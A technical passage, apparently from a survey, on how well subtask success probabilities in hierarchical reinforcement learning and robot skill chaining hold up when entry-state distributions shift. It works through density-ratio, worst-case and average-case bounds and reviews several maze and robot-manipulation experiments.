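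Later papers call the ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines it by comparing how often a policy, often the best one available, visits each state with how likely the learner is to start there. This version covers every state the policy visits, because a learner that never practises in an important state may never discover what to do there. For a finished subtask policy, σ(s) already includes everything that happens after entry, so the ratio needs to cover only the entry states. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) also multiplies by the largest density ratio to transfer a guarantee about a learner's convergence from one start distribution to another.

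*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the ratio is finite only if the start distribution gives some weight to every state that the other distribution can produce. With uniform starts over N states, the ratio is at most N, but over a continuous entry set it is infinite if a robot always arrives at exactly the same point.

The ratio is smallest when the start distribution is the one that occurs in use, which is usually unknown in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a short history of such guarantees, says the 2002 result requires an oracle that supplies the optimal state distribution. DiRL doesn't need an oracle for its entry distributions, because each one depends only on policies it has already trained.

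Mixing distributions is another way to keep the ratio small. *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) analyses a learner that works through a series of gradually changing tasks. The learner draws some start states from those the best policy for the previous task visits, and the rest uniformly. The bound on the ratio then grows with the number of states and with the largest change between consecutive tasks.

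Suppose half the test starts at the doorway come from a chain that arrives at the edge 80% of the time, and the other half are uniform over the patch. Then 42.5% of the starts are at the edge and 57.5% are in the centre. If the success probability is constant within each region, the relevant factor C is at most 1/0.425, or about 2.4, however a later chain arrives. With uniform starts alone, it could be 20.

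### Arrivals outside the tested states

A few arrivals in states that testing never sampled make C infinite, even if they hardly affect the overall success rate. The total variation distance handles this case better. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of states. If this distance between μ and ν is d, then

failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in testing + d.

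Changing ν into μ moves only a share d of the probability, so it can change the failure probability by at most d. If 1% of arrivals are in untested states and the rest follow the test distribution, the failure probability rises by at most 0.01.

The distance is less useful for very reliable subtasks. Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 test runs on average, and the robot arrives at the edge 20% of the time instead of 5%. The distance is 0.15, so the bound on the failure probability is 0.1501. The density ratio is 4, which gives a bound of 0.0004.

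We can also combine the two bounds. If we set aside a share δ of the arrivals, and the rest of ν is at most C times μ everywhere, then the failure probability in use is at most Cε + δ, because the policy might fail on every arrival we set aside. With C = 2, ε = 0.0445 and δ = 0.01, the bound for the doorway is 0.099.

### The worst share of entry states

The density-ratio bound uses only the average failure probability. A tester who knows how σ(s) varies over the entry set can do better by averaging over the worst part of it. For a share α between 0 and 1, the conditional value at risk is the mean of σ(s) over the worst share α of the start distribution. (The name comes from finance, where it describes the average loss in the worst cases.)

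For the doorway with α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of the edge, which has a share of 0.05, and an equal share of the centre. Its mean success probability is (0.30 + 0.99)/2 = 0.645. This equals the success probability given above for a robot that arrives at the edge half the time, which is the worst arrival pattern with a density ratio of at most 10.

This is true in general. The mean over the worst share α equals the lowest average that any entry distribution can give if its density ratio to the start distribution is at most 1/α. The proof constructs that distribution and compares it with the others:

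1. Let W be the worst share α of the start distribution μ, and let t be the success probability at its boundary, so that σ(s) ≤ t inside W and σ(s) ≥ t outside. (If many states have σ(s) = t, include only as much of their weight as W needs.)
2. Let ν* be μ restricted to W and multiplied by 1/α. Its total weight is 1, its density ratio is 1/α, and its average of σ is the mean over the worst share.
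3. Take any other distribution ν with a density ratio of at most 1/α. Since both distributions have total weight 1, the average of σ under ν minus the average under ν* equals the sum of (ν(s) − ν*(s)) × (σ(s) − t).
4. Inside W, ν(s) can't exceed ν*(s), and σ(s) − t is at most 0, so each product is at least 0. Outside W, ν*(s) is 0, and neither factor is negative. The difference is therefore at least 0, so ν can't have a lower average than ν*.

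The table compares this exact worst case for the doorway with the lower bound 1 − Cε, where C = 1/α.

| Density ratio allowed | Worst share α | Mean over the worst share | Bound 1 − Cε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.911 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.852 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.645 | 0.555 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.300 | none |

With α = 1, the measure is the ordinary average. As α shrinks, it approaches the success probability at the worst entry state, excluding any set of states with probability zero under the start distribution. A designer can therefore choose how much change in the entry distribution the guarantee should cover, and use the corresponding mean as p_c.

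The measure requires σ(s) for individual entry states, but one test run per start state gives only a success or a failure. If a tester takes the worst tenth of single-run outcomes at the doorway, 44.5% of them will be failures and their mean will be 0.555. This is the weaker bound in the table, because the tester can't distinguish a few hopeless entry states from a larger group of mediocre ones using these data.

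### Entry distributions that the environment fixes

The averages would stay valid on every route if the earlier policies did not influence the next entry state. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) build this into their model with an entrance function that depends only on the direction of entry, so all exit states that lead to the same neighbouring room are equally good.

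Their high-level model has one state for each direction from which the agent can enter a room. The probability of crossing the room is the policy's mean success over the entrance distribution for that direction. They prove that every planner has exactly the same value in this small model as in the full environment. The proof follows the product rule, and it holds for any choice of route because the direction fixes the entry distribution. If the two corridors to the doorway counted as different directions, the planner would have separate crossing probabilities, 0.9555 and 0.438, and would choose the right corridor.

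The planner therefore has to keep track of how it entered the room, since the best exit may depend on that. The model also needs a separate average for each combination of entry and exit. But designers can then reuse the room policies and their averages on a new map, as long as the entrance distributions stay the same.

Delgrange and colleagues don't know these distributions when they train the policies. They train in each room separately, drawing the agent's starting position uniformly from its possible entry positions and placing the moving obstacles by an arbitrary rule. Afterwards they run the trained policies in random order through the whole building, record the states in which the agent enters rooms, and fit a neural network to these records. *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a later version of the work, reports a data set of size 25,600 for this step.

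If only direction matters, random runs sample the right distribution for each direction, and it doesn't matter that the final planner will choose differently. But the obstacles in the test building move between rooms, so their positions when the agent enters could also depend on how long it took to cross the previous room, or on its route before that. The random runs would then produce a different mixture of histories from the final planner's, and the start distribution would again be wrong.

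#### What the guarantee assumes

Planning with the full rooms is impractical, so the learner also builds a latent model of each room, a much smaller MDP with a map from real states to model states. The planner uses the values from these latent models. Delgrange and colleagues bound the difference between the controller's true value and the value that the latent models predict by

(E + κL/m) / (r × (1 − γ)),

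where

- E is the average total variation distance between the real entrance distributions and the learned ones;
- L is the average error of the latent models in predicting the next state, measured in the training rooms and weighted by how often the controller uses each room and exit;
- κ is a penalty for the change in start distribution between training and use;
- m is a factor that becomes small if runs in some room end after very few steps;
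- r is the share of time steps at which the environment resets, so 1/r is the average length of a run;
- γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes a success after k steps count as γᵏ.

The bound applies to the controller's average value over the initial distribution. It assumes training in a room covers every state the agent keeps visiting there under the controller. If the start distributions in training and in use also give nonzero probability to the same states, κ can be b^|S|, where b is the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any state, in either direction, and |S| is the number of states. Even with b = 1.1 and 100 states, κ would be about 13,800.

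The exponent comes from a general theorem about disturbed Markov chains, but a direct calculation avoids it here. If only the start distribution changes, the expected number of visits to a state in one run rises by at most a factor of b, and the average length of a run falls by at most the same factor. The share of time spent in any state therefore grows by a factor of at most b², which is 1.21 in the example. So the guarantee could be much stronger for a change in start states, as long as training covers the states that matter.

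The other terms would still make the bound too weak for Delgrange and colleagues' experiments. The estimated error of the latent models, L, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the four exit directions, with γ = 0.99. For a single room with no change in start distribution, the bound is L/(r × (1 − γ)), which is at least 48 because r can't exceed 1, while the values lie between 0 and 1. Delgrange and colleagues call their bounds "quite conservative".

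The measured values also cast doubt on the accuracy of the predictions. In a nine-room building where the agent had one life, the latent models predicted a discounted value of 0.138, but 30 test runs gave 0.075. With three lives, the prediction was 0.434 and the measured value was 0.010, although the agent reached its goal in 70% of the runs. The measured value can be this low despite the high success rate because a success after 400 steps counts as only about 0.018 after discounting. But the prediction uses the same discount, so it is still too high by a factor of about 43. The experiment doesn't show how much of this error comes from the learned entrance distributions and how much from the latent models of the rooms.

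## What relying on the worst entry state costs

Setting every p_c to the infimum keeps the high-level model sound but can make its predictions far too low. Suppose each of five subtasks succeeds with probability 0.90 from its worst entry state and 0.99 from the states where the chain starts it. The model guarantees a success probability of only 0.90⁵ (about 0.59), while the chain succeeds with probability 0.99⁵ (about 0.95).

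The every-state condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In the doorway example, which is an extreme case, five crossings succeed with probability 0.951 if the robot always arrives in the centre, although the worst-case success probabilities multiply to about 0.002.

| Subtasks | Guaranteed, infimum 0.90 | Actual, 0.99 from each start | Infimum needed to guarantee 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
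| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.818 | 0.997 |

To guarantee a 0.95 probability of success over five subtasks, the designer would have to cut the failure rate at each subtask's worst entry state from 10% to about 1%, even if the chain never starts a subtask there. When no plan can meet the requirement, one remedy Neary and colleagues suggest is splitting the task into more subtasks. Shorter subtasks may be easier to learn, but each one then needs a higher worst-case success probability.

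### Where the slack comes from

Earlier subtasks may never produce some of the worst entry states. In the ball labyrinth, an entry set includes states with the ball rolling in any direction, even back towards the room it came from, though a ball that has just arrived would normally be rolling forwards. The designer could remove the backward-rolling states from the entry set, but composability would then require removing them from the earlier exit sets too.

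In other cases the chain can reach each worst state, but not all of them in one run. Suppose a robot that successfully crosses a doorway from the edge always straightens up and reaches the next one in the centre. It can then start at the edge of at most three doorways out of five. With success probabilities of 0.90 from the edge and 0.99 from the centre, the chain succeeds with probability at least 0.90³ × 0.99², or about 0.71. The product of infima is still 0.59, because it uses the edge probability at all five doorways.

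The same problem arises in robust MDPs, where the transition probabilities are uncertain. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that the usual method assumes the worst for every state at once, which rarely happens in practice. They instead limit how many times the system can deviate from its normal behaviour. If at most two of the five subtasks can have a bad start, the guarantee rises to 0.90² × 0.99³, or about 0.79. A planner can compute such guarantees by working backward from the goal and counting how many bad starts remain.

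The limit needs a justification. Mannor and colleagues justify it by assuming that deviations are independent and unlikely, but a robot that drifts left may reach every doorway at its edge, in which case its deviations are not independent. More general constraints on which bad cases can occur together also make planning harder. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that finding the worst case for general uncertainty sets is NP-hard even for a fixed policy, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Much of the research therefore lets each state and action have its own worst case, regardless of the others.

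A single bad entry state can also lower the infimum, even if the chain has no chance of landing on it. Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, similarly calls it overly conservative to train classifiers against the worst possible change to their input, and proposes robustness to most changes instead. For subtasks, the designer could exclude a small set of bad entry states and bound the chance of starting in one. If each of five subtasks succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every other state, and starts in an excluded state with probability at most 0.001, the chain succeeds with probability at least 0.951 − 0.005 = 0.946. Unlike an every-state guarantee, this bound requires a limit on how often earlier subtasks stop in excluded states.

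Finally, the proven bound may be lower than the infimum. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trained policies to move between the rooms of a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances. For each policy, it searched for a certificate, a function whose checked properties prove a lower bound on the success probability from every entry state. For six of the subtasks, these bounds ranged from 0.577 to 0.751. Three subtasks with bounds of 0.75 would together guarantee a success probability of only 0.42, yet none of the plotted runs along the verified three-subtask route hit a wall. The plots don't give a success rate, so they can't show how much of the gap between guaranteed and actual success comes from the certificates and how much from bad entry states.

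One comparison in their results suggests that joining subtasks lowers the certified bound. When they certified a route across two rooms as two subtasks, the bounds were 0.751 and 0.714, which multiply to 0.536, compared with 0.577 when they certified it as a single subtask. This may be because a single subtask doesn't have to assume the worst entry state partway along the route, but the policies and certificates also differed.

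### Planning with lower and upper bounds

If the slack comes from differences between the states in a region, a planner can measure those differences and calculate how much they might cost. Jothimurugan and colleagues do this in robust abstract value iteration, a conservative counterpart to their algorithm that plans with averages. With rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, the algorithm works as follows:

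1. For each option and each pair of regions, find the lowest and highest discounted probability of moving from the first region to the second, over all start states in the first. Call these T_inf and T_sup.
2. Find the lowest and highest expected reward along the way, R_inf and R_sup.
3. Compute a lower value for each region. This is the highest value, over all options, of R_inf plus the sum of T_inf times the lower value of each possible next region. Start from zero and repeat until the values settle.
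4. Compute an upper value in the same way from R_sup and T_sup.
5. In each region, choose the option that gives the highest lower value.

From every state in a region, the chosen plan is worth at least the lower value. The best plan that uses the same options is worth at most the upper value.

The plan may still be poor. In the earlier example of two corridors to the doorway, a planner that uses the infimum for the crossing predicts success probabilities of 0.97 × 0.30 = 0.291 for the first route and 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.294 for the second. It takes the second, which succeeds with probability 0.429, although the first would succeed with probability 0.927. Planning with the average led to the same choice but predicted a success probability of 0.936, whereas 0.294 is a true lower bound.

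#### The loss bound

Theorem 3.2 of Jothimurugan and colleagues bounds how much worse the chosen plan can be. Let N be the number of regions, ε_T the largest difference between T_sup and T_inf, and ε_R the largest difference between R_sup and R_inf. If Nε_T < 1 − γ, the plan's expected value is below that of the best plan with the same options by at most

((1 − γ)ε_R + Nε_T) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ − Nε_T)).

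The proof bounds G, the largest gap between a region's upper and lower values. The loss can't exceed G, because the chosen plan is worth at least the lower value and the best plan at most the upper one. G itself has three sources:

- The reward of the next option contributes at most ε_R.
- The spread in transition probabilities contributes at most Nε_T/(1 − γ), because there are N possible next regions and no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ) when each step's reward is at most 1.
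- The gap at the next region contributes at most (γ + Nε_T)G, because the values of T_sup for one option add up to at most γ + Nε_T.

So G ≤ ε_R + Nε_T/(1 − γ) + (γ + Nε_T)G, and solving for G gives the theorem.

With γ = 0.9, nine regions, ε_T = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, the bound is 0.009/(0.1 × 0.091), or about 0.99. If the agent could earn a reward of 1 at every step, values could reach 10, and a loss of 0.99 would be moderate. But if the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, no plan is worth more than 1, so the bound is barely below the largest possible loss.

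The bound is weak partly because the proof is general. When only the goal gives a reward, we can replace the limit 1/(1 − γ) on values with 1, and the bound becomes (ε_R + Nε_T)/(1 − γ − Nε_T), or about 0.099. If each option can also lead to only one other region, we can replace N with 1, which lowers the bound to about 0.010.

The condition Nε_T < 1 − γ is also so strict that an option can violate it even if it always succeeds. Suppose γ = 0.9 and such an option takes nine steps from one side of a region and ten from the other. Its discounted transition probability is then 0.9⁹ = 0.387 or 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, a difference of 0.039. With nine regions, Nε_T is about 0.35, well above the limit of 0.1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

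The theorem is more useful for choosing regions than for predicting performance, and it favours regions whose states give similar results. For deterministic environments where only the goal gives a reward, a companion theorem extends the loss bound to comparisons with the best policy of any kind. This second theorem requires every path to the goal to pass through the chosen regions, as paths between rooms pass through doorways. Jothimurugan and colleagues chose small doorway regions for their experiments on this basis.

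But the set of regions with the smaller loss bound isn't necessarily the better one, since the actual losses may be far below both bounds. Smaller regions don't always reduce the bound, either. Cutting every region in half doubles N, so the bound improves only if ε_T falls by more than half.

For a particular system, the lower and upper values themselves are more informative, because they use each option's own spread instead of the largest spread anywhere. The lower values remain valid even when Nε_T is too large for the theorem. However, Jothimurugan and colleagues say that computing exact bounds is intractable for continuous states, and they suggest estimating them from samples instead. Sampling can miss a bad entry state, so lower values estimated this way are not proven.

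### Splitting the entry set

If bad starts are confined to a known part of the entry set, the designer can give that part its own high-level state. In the doorway, the crossing then has two success probabilities, 0.99 from the centre and 0.30 from the edge. The model also needs to know how often each corridor leads to each part:

| Corridor | Reaches centre | Reaches edge | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
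| First | 0.9215 | 0.0485 | 0.927 |
| Second | 0.196 | 0.784 | 0.429 |

The predictions are now exact, and the planner takes the first corridor. But a corridor now has more than one successful outcome, so the single number p_c that Neary and colleagues use for each subtask is not enough for this model.

The new numbers can also vary with the entry state. Suppose a corridor leads to the centre with probability 0.92 and the edge with probability 0.05 from one entry state, but 0.60 and 0.37 from another. The separate lower bounds are 0.60 for the centre and 0.05 for the edge, which add up to only 0.65, although the corridor succeeds with probability 0.97 from both states. With these bounds, the model's guarantee for the route is 0.609, while the true worst case is 0.705. Adding the bound of 0.97 on total success recovers the 0.705, because the remaining 0.32 of probability must then also go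 to the edge or somewhere better.

A simpler remedy is to count only the centre as a successful arrival. The first corridor's success probability drops from 0.97 to 0.9215, but the crossing's worst-case success probability rises from 0.30 to 0.99. The guarantee for the route becomes 0.912, close to the true success probability of 0.927, and the model still has one number per subtask. The second corridor would need retraining, since it reaches the centre only 20% of the time.

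Splitting can be finer in some places than in others. *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models* (Junges and Spaan, 2022) starts with rough bounds and refines them where the extra detail helps most. In its introductory example, a program repeatedly sends a token over a channel of varying quality. Using one range for all channel qualities gives bounds of 7.68 and 18.75 on the expected total time. Splitting the range in two tightens the bounds to 10.12 and 14.25, and the exact answer is about 12.3. The paper splits a parameter of the subroutine rather than a set of entry states, but the effect is the same, since each part gets a narrower range of outcomes.

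This works well for a doorway with two clearly different parts. If success changes gradually with several variables, the number of parts grows quickly. Dividing each of the ball's four position and velocity coordinates into ten intervals can produce as many as 10,000 cells for one entry set. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that giving every robot heading its own region would require infinitely many regions.

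When there are only a few possible entry states, a planner can treat each one separately. *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Infante, Jonsson and Gómez, 2022) does this for a class of MDPs in which the agent chooses the probabilities of its next states and is penalised for departing from a default behaviour. The method divides a building into rooms and stores a value for each state through which the agent can leave a room. The value of any state inside a room is a weighted sum of the values at that room's exits. The method can find the globally optimal solution because it doesn't combine different boundary states into an average or a minimum.

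Four rooms with 25 states each have nine exit states, including the goal. The method stores 134 numbers for these 100 states, which is more than one per state. For a hundred identical rooms, it stores 486 numbers for 2,500 states, because all the rooms share the same 125 values for their interiors. The saving depends on having few boundary states and many similar rooms.

### Worst case or average

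Relying on the worst entry state is most justified when nobody knows how the subtasks will be combined. If p_c is above the infimum, the subtask succeeds with probability lower than p_c from at least one entry state. A new task could start there, and the model would then overestimate its success. A particular chain may not need a guarantee for every entry state, but a single number per subtask that is safe for every possible task can't be higher than the infimum.

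Such numbers also make it easy to change plans. Jothimurugan and colleagues used robust abstract value iteration to find another route with existing options after an obstacle blocked the old one.

Conservative bounds can rule out good plans, which is the argument for using averages. In the version of the labyrinth where the agent sees only images, Neary and colleagues' planner abandoned a four-subtask route because its predicted success was 0.91, below the required 0.95, and had to train five other subtasks instead. That planner used average estimates, but one that used infima would also reject good routes. The method of Žikelić and colleagues extends a route beyond a region only if the proven probability of reaching that region meets the overall requirement. With a requirement of 0.80, it would reject every route through the six subtasks listed above, however rarely their policies failed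 in practice.

Average-case guarantees are therefore better for a fixed chain, while a library of reusable subtasks needs bounds that hold on any route. Even for a library, it makes sense to look for a small region of bad entry states and split it off or exclude it before accepting a low infimum for the whole entry set.

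## What experiments show about the gap

The gap between a subtask's average success and its success from the worst entry state depends on the policy, so researchers have to measure it. Between 2021 and 2023, they compared planners' predictions with the success of whole chains in simulated mazes. Since 2025, robotics groups have tested skills alone and then in sequence. Most report that success rates drop in sequence, and the drop is very large in the worst chains.

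### Predicted and observed success in the labyrinth

Neary and colleagues say to compare p_c with the infimum of σ_c, but they measure an average. In the grid labyrinth, which has 1,600 states and a 10% chance of a slip, they trained a subtask for 50,000 steps at a time. After each round, they ran the policy 300 times from uniformly random entry states and used the share of successes as p_c. In the ball version, they also started test runs from randomly sampled entry states.

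They call the results "only rough estimates" of the lower bound, particularly for the ball, which has infinitely many entry states per subtask, but argue that the estimates were good enough for planning. More runs would not remove the error, because they would only bring the estimate closer to the average, which is above the infimum whenever σ(s) varies over the entry set. The conference version suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to put a range around the infimum, but with these test runs the inequality gives a range around the average.

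#### The lava room

The planner first chose a route of four subtasks, straight down through the lava rooms. For an overall success probability of 0.95, it required about 0.97 from each of the first two subtasks and almost 1 from the other two. The subtask for the upper lava room reached only 0.88 after all 500,000 of its allotted training steps. Even if the other three subtasks had been perfect, the route's predicted success probability would have been at most 0.88, so the planner switched to the five-subtask route around the lava.

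A low average is enough evidence that a subtask misses its every-state requirement, because the infimum can't be higher than the average. With 300 runs, the 95% interval around 0.88 is about ±0.04, so this policy almost certainly fell short of 0.97 from some entry state. The planner had much weaker grounds for accepting the new route, because the infimum can be far below a high average.

Neary and colleagues blame the slips for the 0.88, but their own image experiment suggests that training was also responsible. In that experiment the agent saw only a picture of its surroundings, yet its policy for the same room averaged 0.94. An agent that knows its exact position and heading can do at least as well as one that sees only pictures, if both have the best possible policy. So 0.88 was probably the limit of that training run and not of the room. (The difference of 0.06 is about 2.6 standard errors,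 so it is unlikely to be chance.)

On the new route, the system passed 0.95 overall after fewer than 2 million training steps in total, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth took about 30 million. In the ball version, the system needed 450,000 steps, and a single policy still failed after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair to the single policy, which wasn't given the entry and exit sets.

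#### Why a close match doesn't test the worst entry state

Neary and colleagues plotted the model's prediction beside the measured success rate of the whole system during training. They present the close match between the two curves as an empirical validation of Theorem 1.

The theorem gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't imply a close match between the predicted and observed rates. If the prediction had used infima, the observed rate could have been far above it. We would expect a close match from the product rule when each p_c is near the subtask's average success in use.

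The predicted success is a product of averages over uniform starts. The observed success rate estimates a product of averages over the induced entry distributions. The infimum appears in neither. Consider two invented systems, each with five doorways:

| | Every crossing succeeds with 0.9555 from anywhere | Centre 0.99, edge 0.30, with 5% of arrivals at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 0.796 | 0.796 |
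| Observed success, with many runs | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Every-state guarantee | 0.796 | 0.002 |

Prediction would match observation perfectly for both systems. The overall success rate couldn't distinguish them, however many times someone ran the chain, even though only the first would be safe on another route.

The match also cannot rule out small prediction errors. If a tester runs each of five subtasks 300 times and the whole chain another 300 times, and overall success is near 0.95, sampling error alone could hide a difference of about 0.035 between the predicted and true probabilities. This is equivalent to failing in 8.5% of runs instead of 5%. Neary and colleagues compared the curves at many points, which helps, but the policies changed from one point to the next.

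Still, the match shows that the states in which the agent entered the labyrinth's rooms were, on the whole, not much harder than random ones. One reason may be that the grid's entry sets are finite and the agent practised from every state in them. The ball version is a harder test, because a ball tends to arrive near the limits of the entry set. Neary and colleagues say its results closely resemble the grid's. If this includes the match, the ball policies did about as well from typical arrivals as from random starts.

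Small entry sets also limit how bad the worst state can be, but not enough to guarantee the required overall success probability of 0.95. If a subtask has four entry states, such as one cell with four possible headings, and its success probability averages exactly 0.99 across them, the worst state could have a success probability of only 0.96. Five such subtasks would guarantee only 0.96⁵, or about 0.815.

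Neary and colleagues also tested predictions on new routes, using four ball labyrinths built from the same six rooms. In the first labyrinth, the system trained three subtasks, using 150,000 steps. In the second, it reused two of them and trained one more, and the measured success rate agreed with the model's prediction. This is better evidence for reuse than the original match because it tested the old estimates in a new chain. However, the test covers very few of the possible room orders, and a chain in which the ball always arrives in a bad state could still fail.

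### Practising from where the plan arrives

A mismatch between practice and use did appear in the mazes of Jothimurugan and colleagues, who designed their algorithm, alternating abstract value iteration, to correct it. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train an option for each step between neighbouring regions, using the current start distribution.
2. Estimate each option's average transition probabilities and rewards over that distribution.
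3. Compute the best plan from the averages.
4. Run the plan, record the states in which the agent enters each region, and mix them into the start distribution.

In the last step, a number α between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the new states:

new start distribution = (1 − α) × old start distribution + α × observed arrivals.

For example, suppose every practice run at a doorway initially starts in the centre, the plan brings the robot to the edge 80% of the time throughout training, and α is 0.5. After one update, 40% of practice runs start at the edge, and after two, 60% do.

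The mixture keeps some practice on the old start states, but it also makes the planner's averages lag behind the arrivals. With the doorway policy unchanged, the estimate after two updates would be 0.99 − 0.69 × 0.6 = 0.576, while the true success probability in use would be 0.438. The error disappears only if the arrivals stabilize. This isn't guaranteed, because retraining changes the policies and the plan, which in turn change the arrivals. Jothimurugan and colleagues offer no performance guarantee for this algorithm and describe the mixing as a heuristic.

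The experiments tested the algorithm in the nine-room and sixteen-room mazes and on a simulated four-legged "ant". Depending on the task, the ant had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, or push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. Averaged over ten runs, the algorithm did substantially better than the rival methods in both mazes and on the bridge task.

Without the updates, as mentioned earlier, the system performed poorly and the robot often got stuck against walls at the boundaries of regions.

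The setup of the maze experiment helps explain this failure. The initial start distribution was uniform over a small square in the middle of each region, so the robot's first practice runs all began away from the boundary. The simulated movement was also deterministic, so a fixed policy that drives into a wall from some state will do so every time it starts there.

The experiment therefore compares practising only in the middle of the region with practising where the plan arrives. It doesn't test uniform sampling over the whole region, which Neary and colleagues used and which would have included some boundary states. A version that kept retraining on uniform starts would show how well that works. Another that updated only the planner's estimates, and left the policies alone, would show how much of the damage came from bad planning.

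#### Smaller entry regions

Jothimurugan and colleagues also varied the regions themselves in the two mazes. They compared three choices:

- **Doorways:** small squares in the doorways between rooms.
- **Room centres:** squares of the same size in the middle of each room.
- **Full rooms:** one large square covering each room.

Doorways gave the highest discounted reward in both mazes. Full rooms did poorly, probably because an option's outcome varies much more over a whole room than over a small square. An option also ends as soon as the robot enters another region, so with full rooms the robot always arrives at the edge of a region, while its first practice runs start in the middle.

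Room centres gave a lower discounted reward than doorways, mostly because the robot took longer to reach the goal. It had to visit the middle of each room and couldn't cut diagonally from one door to the next. Its estimated probability of reaching the goal still rose to 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that small regions are crucial and that placing them at bottlenecks such as doorways is less important. A test with 20 small squares at random points in the nine-room maze supports this. The algorithm still did much better than a rival method that had to find its own intermediate goals, although it needed many more samples than with doorways.

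Small regions probably help because σ(s) can vary less within them, but the experiment measured overall reward and success, not that variation. In the mazes used for the size comparison, the robot's state was also only its position. The comparison didn't include the ant, for which a region limits the body's position but not its leg pose or speed, so even a small region can contain very different entry states.

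### Robot skills alone and in sequence

More recent experiments measure the effect of a handover more directly, by testing a skill from its usual start states and then from the states in which another skill leaves the robot. *Long-VLA* (2025) did this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It tested the same subtasks separately and in a continuous sequence on CALVIN, a benchmark for long robot tasks. The model performed worse in the sequence, and the success rate of individual subtasks fell even when the calculation excluded the effect of earlier failures. The drop was therefore larger than multiplying the separate success rates would predict.

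The most detailed measurements come from Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*. They studied simulated kitchen tasks such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a bottle on a rack. Each skill had its own policy, trained on demonstrations and kept fixed during the tests. They focused on ten three-skill chains, which used 13 different skills in total. The 13 skills succeeded 79% of the time on average when tested alone from their usual start states.

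If the later skills had succeeded at that average rate in the chain, about 55% of runs would have finished (0.885 × 0.79 × 0.79, using the measured rate for the first skill), but only 7.6% did. The table gives the rate for each skill, and its second and third columns count only the runs that reached that skill.

| Condition | First skill | Second skill | Third skill | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
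| Normal chain | 0.885 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Arm returned to its start position, skill retried | 0.882 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.129 |
| Scene restored exactly after a stall | 0.892 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.518 |

The last row is strong evidence that the start states caused the drop. Wagh and colleagues used the simulator to reset the scene to its usual state whenever a skill stalled. The later skills then succeeded about as often as the average skill did alone. Returning the arm and trying again helped much less, so the extra attempt can't explain most of the recovery.

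They also restored parts of the scene separately in a smaller test. The chain succeeded 9.8% of the time without help and 13.2% of the time when only the arm was reset. Resetting the arm and the drawers raised the success rate to 21.2%, while resetting the arm and the objects that earlier skills had moved out of place raised it to 26.8%. Restoring everything raised it to 51.8%. An open drawer and a misplaced bowl can each block the next skill, so removing one obstacle often isn't enough.

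Wagh and colleagues conclude that the robot's own position is not the bottleneck. Their set-up makes this hard to judge because the environment already returned the arm to its start position at every handover, so the arm-only reset tested returning it a second time, after the skill had stalled. The arm's position could matter much more in a chain where the arm continues from wherever it stopped.

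The 7.6% also understates typical success on the benchmark, because Wagh and colleagues chose those ten chains for having success rates of at most 30%. The average over all 20 chains was 28.6%, which implies about 50% for the other ten. For the full benchmark, they report a mean relative drop in success of 45% after one handover and 51% after two. So the loss is usually large, but much smaller than in the worst chains.

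#### Differences that the success criterion misses

Some handovers fail even though nothing in the scene looks out of place. *ManiSkillFormer* (2026) tested a robot on an eleven-step task that included putting toy bricks into a cup and pouring them into a box. The full system uses geometric "contracts" to connect each skill to the requirements of later ones. Without them, the robot often grasped the cup in a place unsuitable for pouring. The grasp succeeded, but the success rate fell sharply when the robot had to rotate the cup.

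The high-level model includes both good and bad grasps of the cup in the exit set and gives them the same probability of success at the next step. The failure then occurs in the rotating skill, although the earlier choice of grasp caused it. Testing the rotating skill alone from good grasps wouldn't reveal the problem.

Training a single policy for the whole task doesn't necessarily avoid the drop. *UniCross* (2026) used one policy for a robot hand that had to grasp an object, move it to a target and then rotate or shift it between its fingers. Even among runs that completed the first two phases, the success rate in the last phase was lower than when the same skill was tested separately. The object could be in a worse position in the hand at the start of the last phase than at the start of a separate test.

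#### A small drop, and an unexplained shortfall

The main counterexample is Nouri and colleagues' cube-lifting arm, whose skills each did almost as well in the chain as alone. This fits the idea that the start distribution matters, because each later skill was trained from its predecessor's end states. But the comparison with the kitchen skills isn't controlled, since those were trained on different tasks and from demonstrations.

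The same paper's navigation experiment had a less encouraging result. The agent had to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, using one skill to reach a place within a room and another to cross a doorway. Training continued until each skill succeeded in 95% of its last 200 practice runs. On ten new layouts, the chained skills succeeded 55.5% of the time, compared with 2% for a single policy without subtasks.

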